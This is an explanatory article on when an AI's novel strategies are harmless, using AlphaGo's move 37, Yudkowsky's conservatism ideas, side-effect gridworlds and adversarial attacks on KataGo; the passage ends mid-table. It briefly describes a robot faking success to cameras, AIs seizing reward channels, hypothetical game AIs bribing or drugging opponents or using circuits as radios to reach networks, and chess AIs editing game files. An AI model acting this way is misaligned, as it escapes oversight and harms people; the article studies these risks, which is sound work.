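# Closed domains where an AI's novel strategies have no outside side effects

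## Why a strange move can be harmless in Go and dangerous elsewhere

A closed domain is a field in which the choice of strategy changes nothing outside the field that anyone cares about. Board games come close to this, and so does formal mathematics, where a computer checks every step of a proof. In such a field, an artificial intelligence (AI) system can use methods that no skilled person would have picked, and their strangeness does no damage. In most other work it might, since a doctor or an engineer who tries something new can injure people who had no say in the matter. So whether it is safe to let an AI find its own methods depends a good deal on the field.

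The usual example of a harmless surprise is a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis recalls that about a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities until this move changed his mind.

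If the commentators had been right, AlphaGo would have lost a game. Three days later it did lose one. In game four, Lee played a brilliant 78th move, AlphaGo answered with a real mistake, and Lee went on to win, according to the day-by-day record in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). The loss had no other effect. AlphaGo had already won the match, and the $1 million prize, which DeepMind had promised to charity if its program won, depended on who won and not on how.

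An expert who saw a drug dose ten times larger than any doctor has given, or a bridge design without a support that every earlier bridge has had, would react much as the Go commentators did. The expert might be wrong, as they were, and the dose or the design might be an advance. But if the expert is right, the patient dies or the bridge falls. It can also be hard to know beforehand whether the expert is right. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued during the match that people who thought they could spot AlphaGo's errors were probably fooling themselves. After game four, he revised this view in a note added to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), saying that most of the program's odd moves were "too smart for humans to comprehend" and a few were simply bad.

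The World Economic Forum's *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (2016) drew a similar contrast within weeks of the match. It compared AlphaGo's victory with the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that members of the public had taught to produce racist messages within a day. It warned that an unpredictable real-world environment may expose a software error. But a program without errors can also do harm if it reaches its goal in a way that wrecks something not included in the goal.

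### Familiar results and familiar methods

One response is to keep the AI close to what people already know. In 2016, Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, were working on a version of this idea called conservatism.

The danger comes from maximising a score that depends on some features of the world and ignores the rest. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that when an objective depends on only k of n variables, a system optimising it will often push the other n − k to extreme values. People may care about one of those. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI meant to make people smile. Its score counts smiles but ignores their size, so the highest score goes to a vast number of microscopic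 smiley faces. Forbidding particular bad solutions does not help much. For example, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop, and if its owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines that flood the workshop instead. These are thought experiments about very capable systems, not reports of real events.

A conservative concept is a fairly simple rule for sorting cases that also lets in as few cases as possible. *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, the online reference work where Yudkowsky set out many of these ideas, gives the example of a teacher who approves 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but this also admits −1 and 9<sup>999</sup>, which are quite unlike anything the teacher approved. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits just as well and admits only nine numbers, and "primes from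 3 to 19" admits seven. Admitting only the four approved numbers would be narrower still, but that is a list rather than a rule, and a learner who used it could never produce a new example.

In Yudkowsky's main example, an AI has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Its trainers show it five burritos and five other things. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates them and then makes whatever fits that rule best, the result might contain botulinum toxin, because none of the ten examples shows that poison is bad. The trainers could add a burrito laced with botulinum and label it bad, but they would then need another example for every other poison, including the ones they haven't thought of. A conservative concept is supposed to make this unnecessary. The five good burritos contain no poison, so a sixth that closely resembles them probably won't either.

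The resemblance has to be in the burrito itself rather than in a picture of it, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a wholesome one. A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* recounts a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn about this kind of confusion. Researchers demonstrated a task to a robot (putting a block into a slot, as the commenter remembers it), trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to achieve success. The robot held the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was far away. The researchers apparently fixed the problem by giving the robot data on its joint positions.

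Yudkowsky distinguishes what an AI produces from how it produces it, and calls a plan conservative if it reaches the goal by steps that resemble the ones people normally take or have already approved. Buying ingredients at a shop and cooking them is a conservative plan for making a burrito, while building molecular machinery to assemble one is not, even if the burrito comes out the same.

An AI can satisfy a conservative concept and still follow a terrible plan. Taylor and colleagues imagine asking an AI to build a house for a homeless family, and the AI tearing down nearby houses for the materials. The new house could be completely ordinary and so fit a conservative concept of a house. In their medical example, an AI looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease might rent computers and search through possible remedies, or it might fill the world with robotic laboratories that work quickly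 but damage the biosphere. Both plans could produce equally good cures.

The *outcome* is the end state by which people judge success, such as a won game, a proved theorem or a finished house. The *means* are the moves, steps or plan that lead to it. A *novel strategy* consists of means that skilled people would not have used or expected, such as move 37. A *side effect* is a change that the means cause but that is not part of the intended outcome, such as the loss of the neighbours' homes. An *open task* is one that an AI carries out in the world, where its actions can change things the task description does not mention. People have had time to discover the side effects of familiar means, but not those of a novel strategy.

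### What caution about means would cost

Insisting on conservative planning everywhere would be sensible if it didn't also rule out good unusual moves. A planner that kept to what Go professionals normally do would never have played move 37. Taylor and colleagues call the ability to solve problems in surprising ways "a feature, not a bug", though they add that a system with this ability also gets better at finding exploits that satisfy the letter of a goal but not its purpose. Hassabis wants more such surprises in science. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, discovered a new way to multiply matrices, which he describes as a "Move 37 moment".

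*Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a reader's repost of a later list of safety principles from Yudkowsky's fiction, says that a machine should generally not use a genetically engineered banana if an ordinary one would solve its problem. It should also look for an adequate solution, not the best one. The list makes an exception for problems in "a small formal space known at compile time", meaning a space that the programmers had fully laid down before the program ran. Go is not small, with about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, but its rules are short and people know all of them. The general ban exists because extreme solutions tend to break something else, and in a formal space there may be nothing else to break.

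Yudkowsky also suggests a milder policy for the open cases: let the AI plan freely, and have it flag any unusual step so that a user can check it. This works only if the user can judge the step. The commentators in Seoul were as well placed as anyone to judge a strange Go move, and their first reaction was wrong. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the 11th century who, even if shown the design of an air conditioner, would throw it away because they do not know how pressure relates to heat.

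Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone needed to build in conservatism. In a comment on the burrito page, Christiano (2016) argued that what matters is whether people have a judge, meaning a process they can actually run to determine whether something is a burrito. An AI that earns its reward from such a judge will do well by making things that are definitely burritos. The judge could also be more powerful than the AI. If it examines one case in a hundred, it can use fifty times as much computation on that case as the AI did, and checking will still take only half as much computation overall as production. Yudkowsky asked what would stop the AI from seizing control of the reward channel, or from using a poison that the judge's builders had never heard of. Christiano accepted that building a good enough judge would require solving several big research problems.

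A burrito can meet an AI's criteria for a good one and still contain a poison that those criteria don't cover, so a mismatch between the criteria and what people want is a serious problem. This problem hardly arises in Go because the rules determine who has won, at least as long as both players only make moves on the board.

### Logical chess and real-world chess

Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes logical chess from real-world chess. In logical chess, the universe consists only of the board and two disembodied players, and the rules of chess are the laws of physics, so a bishop physically cannot leave its diagonal. Real-world chess has a table, a room and an opponent with a body. A player determined to win can bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or wait until the opponent looks away and rearrange the pieces. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds bribing the referees,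 sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated, and making badly designed circuits work as a radio to reach a nearby wireless network. A *logical game* is any game treated as if its rules were the only laws of physics, so none of these tricks exists in it.

A companion page, *rich domain*, calls a domain rich when people cannot search through all its best strategies and cannot set firm limits on what might happen in it. The page lists examples from least to most rich: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet, and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go, though it is a trivial puzzle by comparison, because two people playing across a table can affect each other in far more ways than any sequence of Go moves allows. The difficulty of a game is therefore a poor guide to whether it is closed.

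Strictly speaking, no physical activity is closed, since everything acts on everything else. Yudkowsky's example is a pebble thrown on Earth, which exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon. Arbital's page on rich domains sets this case aside because an AI could not identify any effect of the pull that it could control. The definition of a closed domain also refers only to changes that people care about, so that it counts a player's effect on an opponent's health but not a pebble's effect on the Moon.

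The match in Seoul was real-world Go against a human, but it behaved like a logical game because AlphaGo could only choose moves. It could not, for example, drug Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought that it probably had no model of human beings and played as though its opponent were another AlphaGo. A more general system with the same instruction to win and access to a computer network would have other options, so limiting its task to a game of Go would not make it safe.

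Anyone deciding whether an AI may choose its own means in a particular field therefore has to state exactly what must be true for a novel strategy to be harmless, rather than rely on the field's name. They then have to check whether the field meets those conditions in practice, including the software that runs it and the people who take part. The same questions come up again wherever a result is used, because a proof can end up supporting a security system, and a molecule designed by a computer program can end up in a patient. In engineering and medicine, some of the conditions will usually fail. People then have to decide how much to restrict the AI's freedom, and whether some part of the job, such as a search inside a simulation, is closed enough for the AI to keep using novel strategies.

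## Stating the conditions under which novelty costs nothing

A novel strategy is harmless if it affects nobody outside the game (*isolation*) and only the result counts inside it (*outcome-only value*). Both were true of AlphaGo's games. When both conditions hold, a bizarre strategy is worth the same as a familiar one that wins equally often. A few lines of algebra show why, and what goes wrong when one condition fails.

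### The argument

Divide the world at the end of a task into two parts and write it as a pair (s, e). The domain state s is everything inside the domain, such as the position on a Go board and the moves that led to it. The surroundings e are everything else, from the players' health to the electricity bill. The outcome o is whichever feature of s decides success, such as who won. Suppose that the value of the whole situation to people is

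value = u(o) + v(e),

where u gives the worth of the outcome and v the worth of the surroundings.

A strategy rarely settles o and e for certain, since an opponent may blunder and the weather may turn. Instead, each strategy π gives every possible outcome and every possible state of the surroundings a probability. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if its two parts are related, so the expected value of π is

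Σ P(o | π) u(o) + Σ P(e | π) v(e).

Isolation means that P(e | π) is the same for every strategy the AI could choose, so the sum over e is a constant. Outcome-only value means that o is the only part of s that matters, so the formula uses u(o) rather than a function of all of s. If two strategies lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the sum over o is also equal for both, so they have the same expected value, however strange either one looks.

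A novel strategy can still be a mistake, but the only harm is losing more often. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a strategy that wins 50% of the time is worth 0.1 less than one that wins 60% of the time.

Testing for isolation means comparing strategies with each other, not with doing nothing. A Go match uses electricity and draws an audience whatever moves the players choose. The surroundings can also change during the match. A spectator may fall ill, as long as the choice of moves makes this no more or less likely. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) instead compares the agent's behavior with a default course of action, such as doing nothing, and doesn't count a bad event as the agent's side effect if it would have happened by default.

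Adding u(o) to v(e) assumes that a win is worth the same whatever the surroundings. Suppose a sponsor tosses a coin before a game and pays $2 for a win if it lands heads, but nothing if it lands tails. One strategy wins only after heads and another only after tails. Each wins half its games and neither affects the coin, but the first earns $1 a game on average and the second earns nothing. In a case like this, two strategies are equally good only if they give each *combination* of outcome and surroundings the same probability.

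### A vase on the shortest route

AI safety researchers often illustrate side effects with a vase. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Later researchers built the example into small grid worlds, in which an agent moves one square at a time.

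A robot starts at the left end of the middle row of a grid three squares high and five wide, and has to reach the right end of that row. The straight route takes four steps, and a detour through the top row takes six. Arriving is worth 10, however long it takes. While the grid is empty, both conditions hold and both routes are worth 10. A route that wandered over every other square first would also be worth 10.

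If a vase stands on the middle square, the robot breaks it by entering that square. The vase is worth 20 to its owner whole and nothing broken. If it counts as part of the surroundings, isolation fails. The straight route is worth 10 + 0 = 10 and the detour 10 + 20 = 30, but a robot that scores points only for arriving has no reason to prefer the detour. Programmers often deduct points for each step as well, to discourage delay. With a deduction of one point per step, the straight route scores 6 and the detour 4, so the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase.

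Drawing the domain's boundary around the whole room puts the vase inside s. Isolation then holds again, because nothing outside the room changes, but outcome-only value fails, because people care about something in the room besides the robot's arrival. The routes are still worth 10 and 30, and the vase still breaks. If somebody thought of the vase beforehand, they could define success as arriving with the vase intact. The two routes would then have different outcomes, and the robot's score would reflect that.

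Value can depend on more than the outcome even when nothing breaks. Suppose there is no vase, but the owner is waiting for the box and each step of delay subtracts 1. The straight route is then worth 6 and the detour 4, though both end with the robot in the same place.

Experiments with learning agents largely match the arithmetic. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (2024), an agent has to pick up a key and reach an exit, with a vase on the shortest path. After training with Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward each action tends to bring, it ran into the vase 215 times in 300 test episodes. The count fell to zero when the reward included a language model's judgements. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses two scores in a puzzle with a box that the agent can push. The reward, which represents what the designer wrote down, is for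 reaching a goal. The performance score, which represents what the designer wanted, also subtracts 5 if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, because it cannot undo either.

A novel strategy is more likely than a familiar one to cause a side effect that nobody has thought of. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) presents a method for guessing a person's preferences from how they left a room. For example, if a battery is missing and a toy train is running, the method infers that the person, Alice, wants the train to run. But in one test room, a vase stands directly on the robot's route and far from any route Alice would sensibly take. Her past behaviour gives no evidence about this vase, so the method gives it almost no weight and the robot breaks it.

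### When isolation is only approximate

Isolation is rarely perfect. A computer gets warmer when it runs more computation, and a robot on a safe route may slip. It is therefore useful to know how much harm a small failure of isolation can cause.

Let P and Q be the probability distributions of the surroundings under two strategies. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. *STATS 217*, a set of lecture notes on random processes, also gives it as half the sum of |P(e) − Q(e)| over all states e. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no state in common. If v<sub>max</sub> and v<sub>min</sub> are the values of the best and worst surroundings that either strategy could produce, then

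difference in expected v ≤ (v<sub>max</sub> − v<sub>min</sub>) × TV(P, Q).

The proof starts from a result in the notes that if a function f always lies between −1 and 1, its averages under P and Q differ by at most 2 × TV(P, Q). Let m be the midpoint between v<sub>min</sub> and v<sub>max</sub>, and r half the distance between them. Then f = (v − m)/r lies between −1 and 1, and v = m + r·f. Subtracting one average of v from the other cancels m, so the averages differ by at most 2r × TV(P, Q), which equals (v<sub>max</sub> − v<sub>min</sub>) × TV(P, Q).

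The notes also describe a more intuitive way to see this bound, called coupling, which amounts to imagining the two strategies running side by side in paired worlds. With the best possible pairing, the surroundings differ only with probability TV(P, Q). Nothing is lost when they are the same, and the loss can't exceed the range of v when they differ, so the expected loss is at most TV(P, Q) times that range.

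Suppose the robot on the detour slips and breaks the vase 2% of the time, while a person carrying the box never would. The distance is 0.02 and the range is 20, so the expected loss from the robot's choice is at most 0.4. The loss equals this limit because the vase has only two states.

The stakes can matter more than the quality of the isolation. A Go program on a home computer might adopt a new style of play that requires much more calculation. The electricity bill is then always higher than it would have been, so the distance is 1 and isolation has failed completely, but the increase is never more than $2. A program that runs a chemical plant might find a new procedure that makes the same amount of product but raises the chance of a toxic leak into the nearby town by 1 in 10,000. If the leak is the only relevant change and would do $5 billion of damage, the distance is just 0.0001, but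 the expected cost is $500,000.

It is also hard to show that the distance is as small as 0.0001. A strategy that nobody has used has no accident record. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 10,000 per run, there is about a 37% chance that 10,000 trial runs will produce no leak. Ruling out a chance that large with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a leak. When the stakes are high, people will usually need a physical reason why the strategy can't reach the thing they care about, such as the absence of any pipe between the plant and the town's water. They also need a realistic v<sub>min</sub>, because the formula sets no limit if nobody can say how bad the worst case is.

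Small changes can also add up. The distances obey the triangle inequality, so ten successive changes of strategy that each shift the surroundings by up to 0.01 may together shift them by up to 0.1. A reviewer who compares each new strategy only with the one before it could approve all ten without noticing the total shift.

### Features that help without making novelty harmless

Games have other features that make them convenient for AI, but these are not the reason that strange moves do no damage. *Game Playing*, Epstein's survey of game programs, lists unambiguous rules, clearly defined states and transitions, and freedom from noise. It also defines the outcome of a contest as the value that the rules give to its final position. The definition of a game therefore comes close to including outcome-only value, but no part of it guarantees isolation.

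Complete, known rules let an AI predict what its actions will do, but that alone does not prevent side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) attributes side effects to gaps in an agent's objective as well as in its model of the world. Ignorance can cause them. The paper mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. But a robot with a perfect model of what happens to a vase when something hits it will still hit the vase if its score doesn't account for damage to vases.

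Full observation isn't sufficient either, because the robot can see the vase and still drive into it. It also isn't necessary for a closed domain. Epstein's definition of a game includes poker, in which players can't see each other's cards, and an unusual bluff harms nobody when the game is played for matchsticks.

An AI can fail many times while it learns if its environment is easy to reset. Epstein reports that TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, trained on millions of contests between two copies of itself. A reset removes harm if it restores everything people care about, as restarting a simulated room does. Restarting restored the vase after each of the 215 test episodes in which the agent hit it, but a robot in a real house would have needed a new vase each time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can filter out an agent's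 action after it has deleted a file, sent an email or made a payment. A backup may restore the file, but it can't erase what people learned from the email.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore assume that the environment does not reset after a task, so an agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it in a later task. They also show why it isn't enough to reward an agent for being able to return to the starting state. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is irreversible, so such a reward treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire as equally bad.

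An exact checker that takes little compute lets an AI try a huge number of odd candidates and keep the ones that meet the specification. But a checker that tests only whether a robot has reached its destination will pass a route that breaks a vase as well as one that avoids it. Inspecting the vase afterwards can detect the damage but can't prevent it. To prevent harm, the checker has to run before anyone acts on the result, and its specification has to cover the harm in question. For example, a program could plan routes on a computer while a checker rejects any that cross the vase's square. The program could then safely propose any route, however strange, provided that the planning itself had no effect on the room and the vase was the only thing at risk.

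A domain can be closed even if it has almost none of these features. For example, someone making up a tune in their head has no complete rules to follow and no exact test of whether the tune is good, but no tune they try will damage anything.

### Older ideas about leaving the rest of the world out

Computer scientists and decision theorists have long had to decide what a program or a person may ignore. They have developed several ideas that resemble isolation, but none is identical to it.

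Krakovna and colleagues relate side effects to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how to tell a reasoning program what an action does not change. Suppose a program is given the facts that a person has a telephone and looks up a number in the phone book. It can't conclude that the person can make the call unless it also has a statement that looking up a number leaves the telephone where it was. With n possible actions and m facts, a programmer might have to write m × n such statements. One remedy is to list what each action changes and assume that everything else stays the same.

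Isolation is a very broad claim about what actions leave unchanged, namely that no choice of strategy changes anything people care about outside the domain. The frame problem concerns how to write down such claims and reason with them, whereas a domain is isolated only if the claim is true. A programmer can solve the frame problem by having a robot assume that moving changes only its own position, but the robot will still break a vase if it knocks one over.

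*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) is about what a database can leave unstated. If an airline's database has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103, a user concludes that the flight doesn't connect them. Reiter calls this the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything that can't be proved from the database is treated as false. In another example, there are four teachers, a, b, c and d, and the database records that a and b teach student B. Under the closed-world assumption, c and d don't teach B. Without it, the database can't show who doesn't teach B, because a missing entry might just be a gap in the records.

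Reiter warns that the assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. It can also produce a contradiction. If a database records that either the vase or the lamp will fall, but doesn't establish which, the assumption implies that neither will fall. Reiter proves that this can't happen in a large class of databases, which exclude such "either-or" facts.

The closed-world assumption concerns missing knowledge, whereas a domain is closed if actions in it have no effects outside it. A poker game can be closed even though the players don't know each other's cards. A robot with a complete list of the objects in a room still has an open task if it can break them. The assumption is especially risky with novel strategies, because it treats a strategy nobody has tried as having no side effects just because none are on record.

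The statistician Leonard Savage came closest to stating isolation itself. His *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) says that a perfectly rational person would make one decision in a lifetime, choosing a complete plan for every possible future. Savage calls this ridiculous as practical advice. People instead consider a *small world*, a simplified version of a decision that lumps together many states of the full "grand world". Savage thinks even a picnic or a game of chess is too large to plan completely, but *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) says that a game counts as a small world "almost by definition". Savage was thinking of how many plans a player would have to compare, while Binmore presumably means that the rules fix in advance everything that can happen, so no unforeseen kind of event can upset the player's calculations.

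Savage then sets a condition for safely analysing a small world on its own. The average difference in worth between any two prizes must be the same whichever event in the small world occurs. For example, the prize for a bet might be an umbrella worth 3 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry. If the chance of rain is 50%, a bet on rain is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a bet on dry weather 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An observer who assumed the umbrella's worth was fixed would conclude that the bettor thinks rain three times as likely as dry weather, which means a 75% chance of rain. The bettor's choices can be consistent and still mislead the observer, because the small world leaves out how the weather changes the umbrella's worth.

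A lottery normally meets the condition. As Savage says, the numbers drawn have no bearing on an ordinary person's life except through the rules of the lottery. If "the strategy chosen" replaces "the numbers drawn", this statement comes very close to describing a closed domain. The reworded statement also rules out the sponsor's coin, where the worth of a win depended on something outside the game. But unlike a lottery drum, a capable AI might choose a strategy for its effects outside the game. Savage found no general test for a satisfactory small world and left the matter largely to judgement and experience.

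### Rich domains

Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich* if people can neither search through all the best strategies nor set firm limits on what can happen in it. The term concerns whether people can anticipate what an AI might do. According to Arbital, almost all real-world problems are in rich domains, or may be for all we know, because most real things are entangled with many others.

Since "almost all" is vague, the page turns the claim into a rule about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under this rule, people should assume that a superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being "cognitively uncontainable", meaning they can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can and can't do. The exception is a system whose options are hardly more complicated than reporting whether a statement has a proof from the standard axioms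 of set theory.

The page gives no calculation for the figure of one in three, which is better read as a cautious rule for designers than as an estimate. Yudkowsky (2015) also limits the claim with an example of an opponent that is unpredictable only within a game. In Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice playing a powerful chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but can be quite sure that it won't reach out and upset the board.

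However, the novice's confidence rests on what this particular program can do, not on anything about chess. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the game. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the player can't use the radio trick to get onto the Internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent. That is far-fetched for an ordinary game program, but less so for a highly capable general system.

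A domain's richness also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Go is rich, yet a strange move does no harm. A lever that opens a dam has only two positions, and anyone can predict what each will do, but it would be unwise to let an AI experiment with it. To tell whether a domain is closed, someone therefore has to find a limit on what *any* strategy could do to the surroundings, which doesn't require foreseeing the AI's strategies. For a Go program, this means looking at where its output goes, what else the computer is connected to, and how people who see its moves might respond.

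## Checking a game: the rules, and the program that runs them

Neither the rules of Go nor the set-up of the match in Seoul gave AlphaGo a way to hurt anyone. In several later chess experiments, the AI players could change the game's files or get outside help, and some did.

### How AlphaGo reached move 37

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later worked similarly. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical Go position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every way a game might continue. AlphaGo used neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, to choose which continuations to examine.

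The *policy network* assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, an online Go server. For each position, training raised the probability of the move the human had played. On positions it had not seen, the network picked the human's move 57% of the time. It therefore predicts the moves people play, which don't always lead to a win.

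DeepMind copied the policy network and trained the copy to win by having it play against its own earlier versions. The only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the margin didn't matter. After training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. DeepMind then had the copy play itself in over 30 million games and took one position from each to train the *value network*, which predicts who will win from a given position. It used only one position per game because a network trained on every position had memorised the results of particular games and judged new positions badly.

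During a game, AlphaGo combines the networks in a *tree search*. The tree starts from the current position and branches into possible moves, replies, replies to those replies, and so on. AlphaGo goes through the tree many thousands of times, and each pass has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each point until reaching the edge of the tree.
2. If the search has come this way often enough, add the next position to the tree and use the policy network to give each legal move there a probability.
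3. Estimate who will win from the position reached. AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of one quick game, which a much faster and cruder policy plays out to the end.
4. Update the visit count and average result of every move along the path.

When the search stops, AlphaGo plays the move that it has visited most often.

The score in step 1 is

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits).

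Q is the move's average result so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move. "Visits" counts how often the search has tried this move, and "total visits" counts how often it has tried any move from the same position. The constant c, which DeepMind set to 5, controls how much AlphaGo explores. Everything after Q is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. The bonus is large for moves that people often play, and it shrinks as the search visits a move. It slowly grows while the search tries other moves instead, because total visits keeps rising.

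### What the figure of 1 in 10,000 measures

According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, the 1 in 10,000 figure was the policy network's estimate of the probability that a human player would choose the move. This fits how DeepMind trained the program. The figure is P in the formula.

The 1-in-10,000 estimate comes from a network that had learned from strong players on KGS, not from a count of how often people played the move in similar positions. A professional at Lee's level might have been more or less likely to play it. P doesn't measure how good the move was, or the chance that AlphaGo would play it, which also depended on Q. AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them in the search, so the P for move 37 may not have been exactly 0.0001 there.

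AlphaGo used a network trained on human games to choose which moves to examine. DeepMind tried a stronger copy of that network in its place, but AlphaGo played worse. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves, whereas the copy concentrates on the one it rates best. AlphaGo therefore started from the moves people tend to play and departed from them when its search favored others.

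### How a rare move gets its turn

A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose a rare move has P = 0.0001, and the search hasn't visited it yet, so its Q is 0. It competes with a usual move that has P = 0.3, has received half of all visits, and has a Q of 0.10, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. With c = 5, the scores are:

| Total visits | Rare move | Usual move |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 + 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05 | 0.10 + 5 × 0.3 × 100 / 5,001 = 0.13 |
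| 100,000 | 0 + 5 × 0.0001 × 316 / 1 = 0.158 | 0.10 + 5 × 0.3 × 316 / 50,001 = 0.109 |

At 10,000 visits, the search passes over the rare move. At 100,000, it tries it. The two scores cross at about 51,000 visits.

One visit halves the rare move's bonus, from 0.158 to 0.079. If that visit gives a Q of 0.3, the move's new score is 0.379, far above the usual move's 0.109, and the search will keep returning to it. If the visit gives a Q of −0.2, the score drops to −0.121, and if nothing else changes, the search won't return to the move until the total reaches about 1.5 million visits.

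AlphaGo may find a promising move too late to play it, because it plays the most visited move and the usual move in this example is already 50,000 visits ahead. The match version therefore searched longer if the most visited move did not have the highest Q. It also searched during the opponent's turn and kept the relevant part of the tree between turns.

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that move 37 must have had a very high Q to overcome such a low P. Bailey credits the value network for the high Q, because the policy that plays the quick games had learned only from human play. In Bailey's view, the move was not inevitable, because training involves many random choices and another copy of AlphaGo might never have come across such moves while playing itself. Bailey also wonders whether the search could have missed the move. Under the formula, the search would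 eventually try every legal move, since an unvisited move's bonus grows without limit, but a program playing on a clock has to stop long before then.

### The two conditions applied to move 37

Any alternative to move 37 would have put one stone on a different point of the board and changed almost nothing outside the game. AlphaGo's time was also limited to two hours per player, followed by overtime. According to Google's record of game two, both players used their full two hours and went into overtime.

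AlphaGo's move had some effects outside the game. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply, and people have studied the move ever since, and some have changed how they play. But AlphaGo could affect people only through the positions of the stones, which could not injure a spectator or damage the hotel.

Outcome-only value held almost as well, since only wins counted in the match, as in AlphaGo's training. Spectators may also have wanted a beautiful game, and an ugly win could have disappointed them. That would be a small but real loss of value inside the domain.

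### Harmless moves can be wrong

Google DeepMind also gives a figure of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in game four. AlphaGo may have been unready for it because the program uses the same selection formula to choose which of the opponent's replies to examine, and a reply with P = 0.0001 can remain unvisited in a position that the search has reached 10,000 times. Positions further down the tree get fewer visits than the current one, so the search takes even longer to reach unlikely replies there. AlphaGo had been ahead until move 78. Aja Huang, one of its developers, said in June 2016 that the team had since fixed the weakness and that the corrected program would have kept its lead.

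Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a much larger weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained programs solely to beat it. Each program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. In the games themselves, the program could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

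One attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The attacker left stones inside KataGo's territory and induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Human players would usually agree that such stones were dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules used in these games have no such step, so KataGo got no points for that territory. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

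A new attacker, trained against the patched program, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this attacker. It still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

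The attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. But a Go expert on the research team learned the trick from its game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, to see whether the old type caused the weakness. The table combines their results with those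 of Wang and colleagues. The figures from Wang and colleagues are for the 2022 and 2023 networks listed without a month.

| Program attacked | Defence | Visits per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
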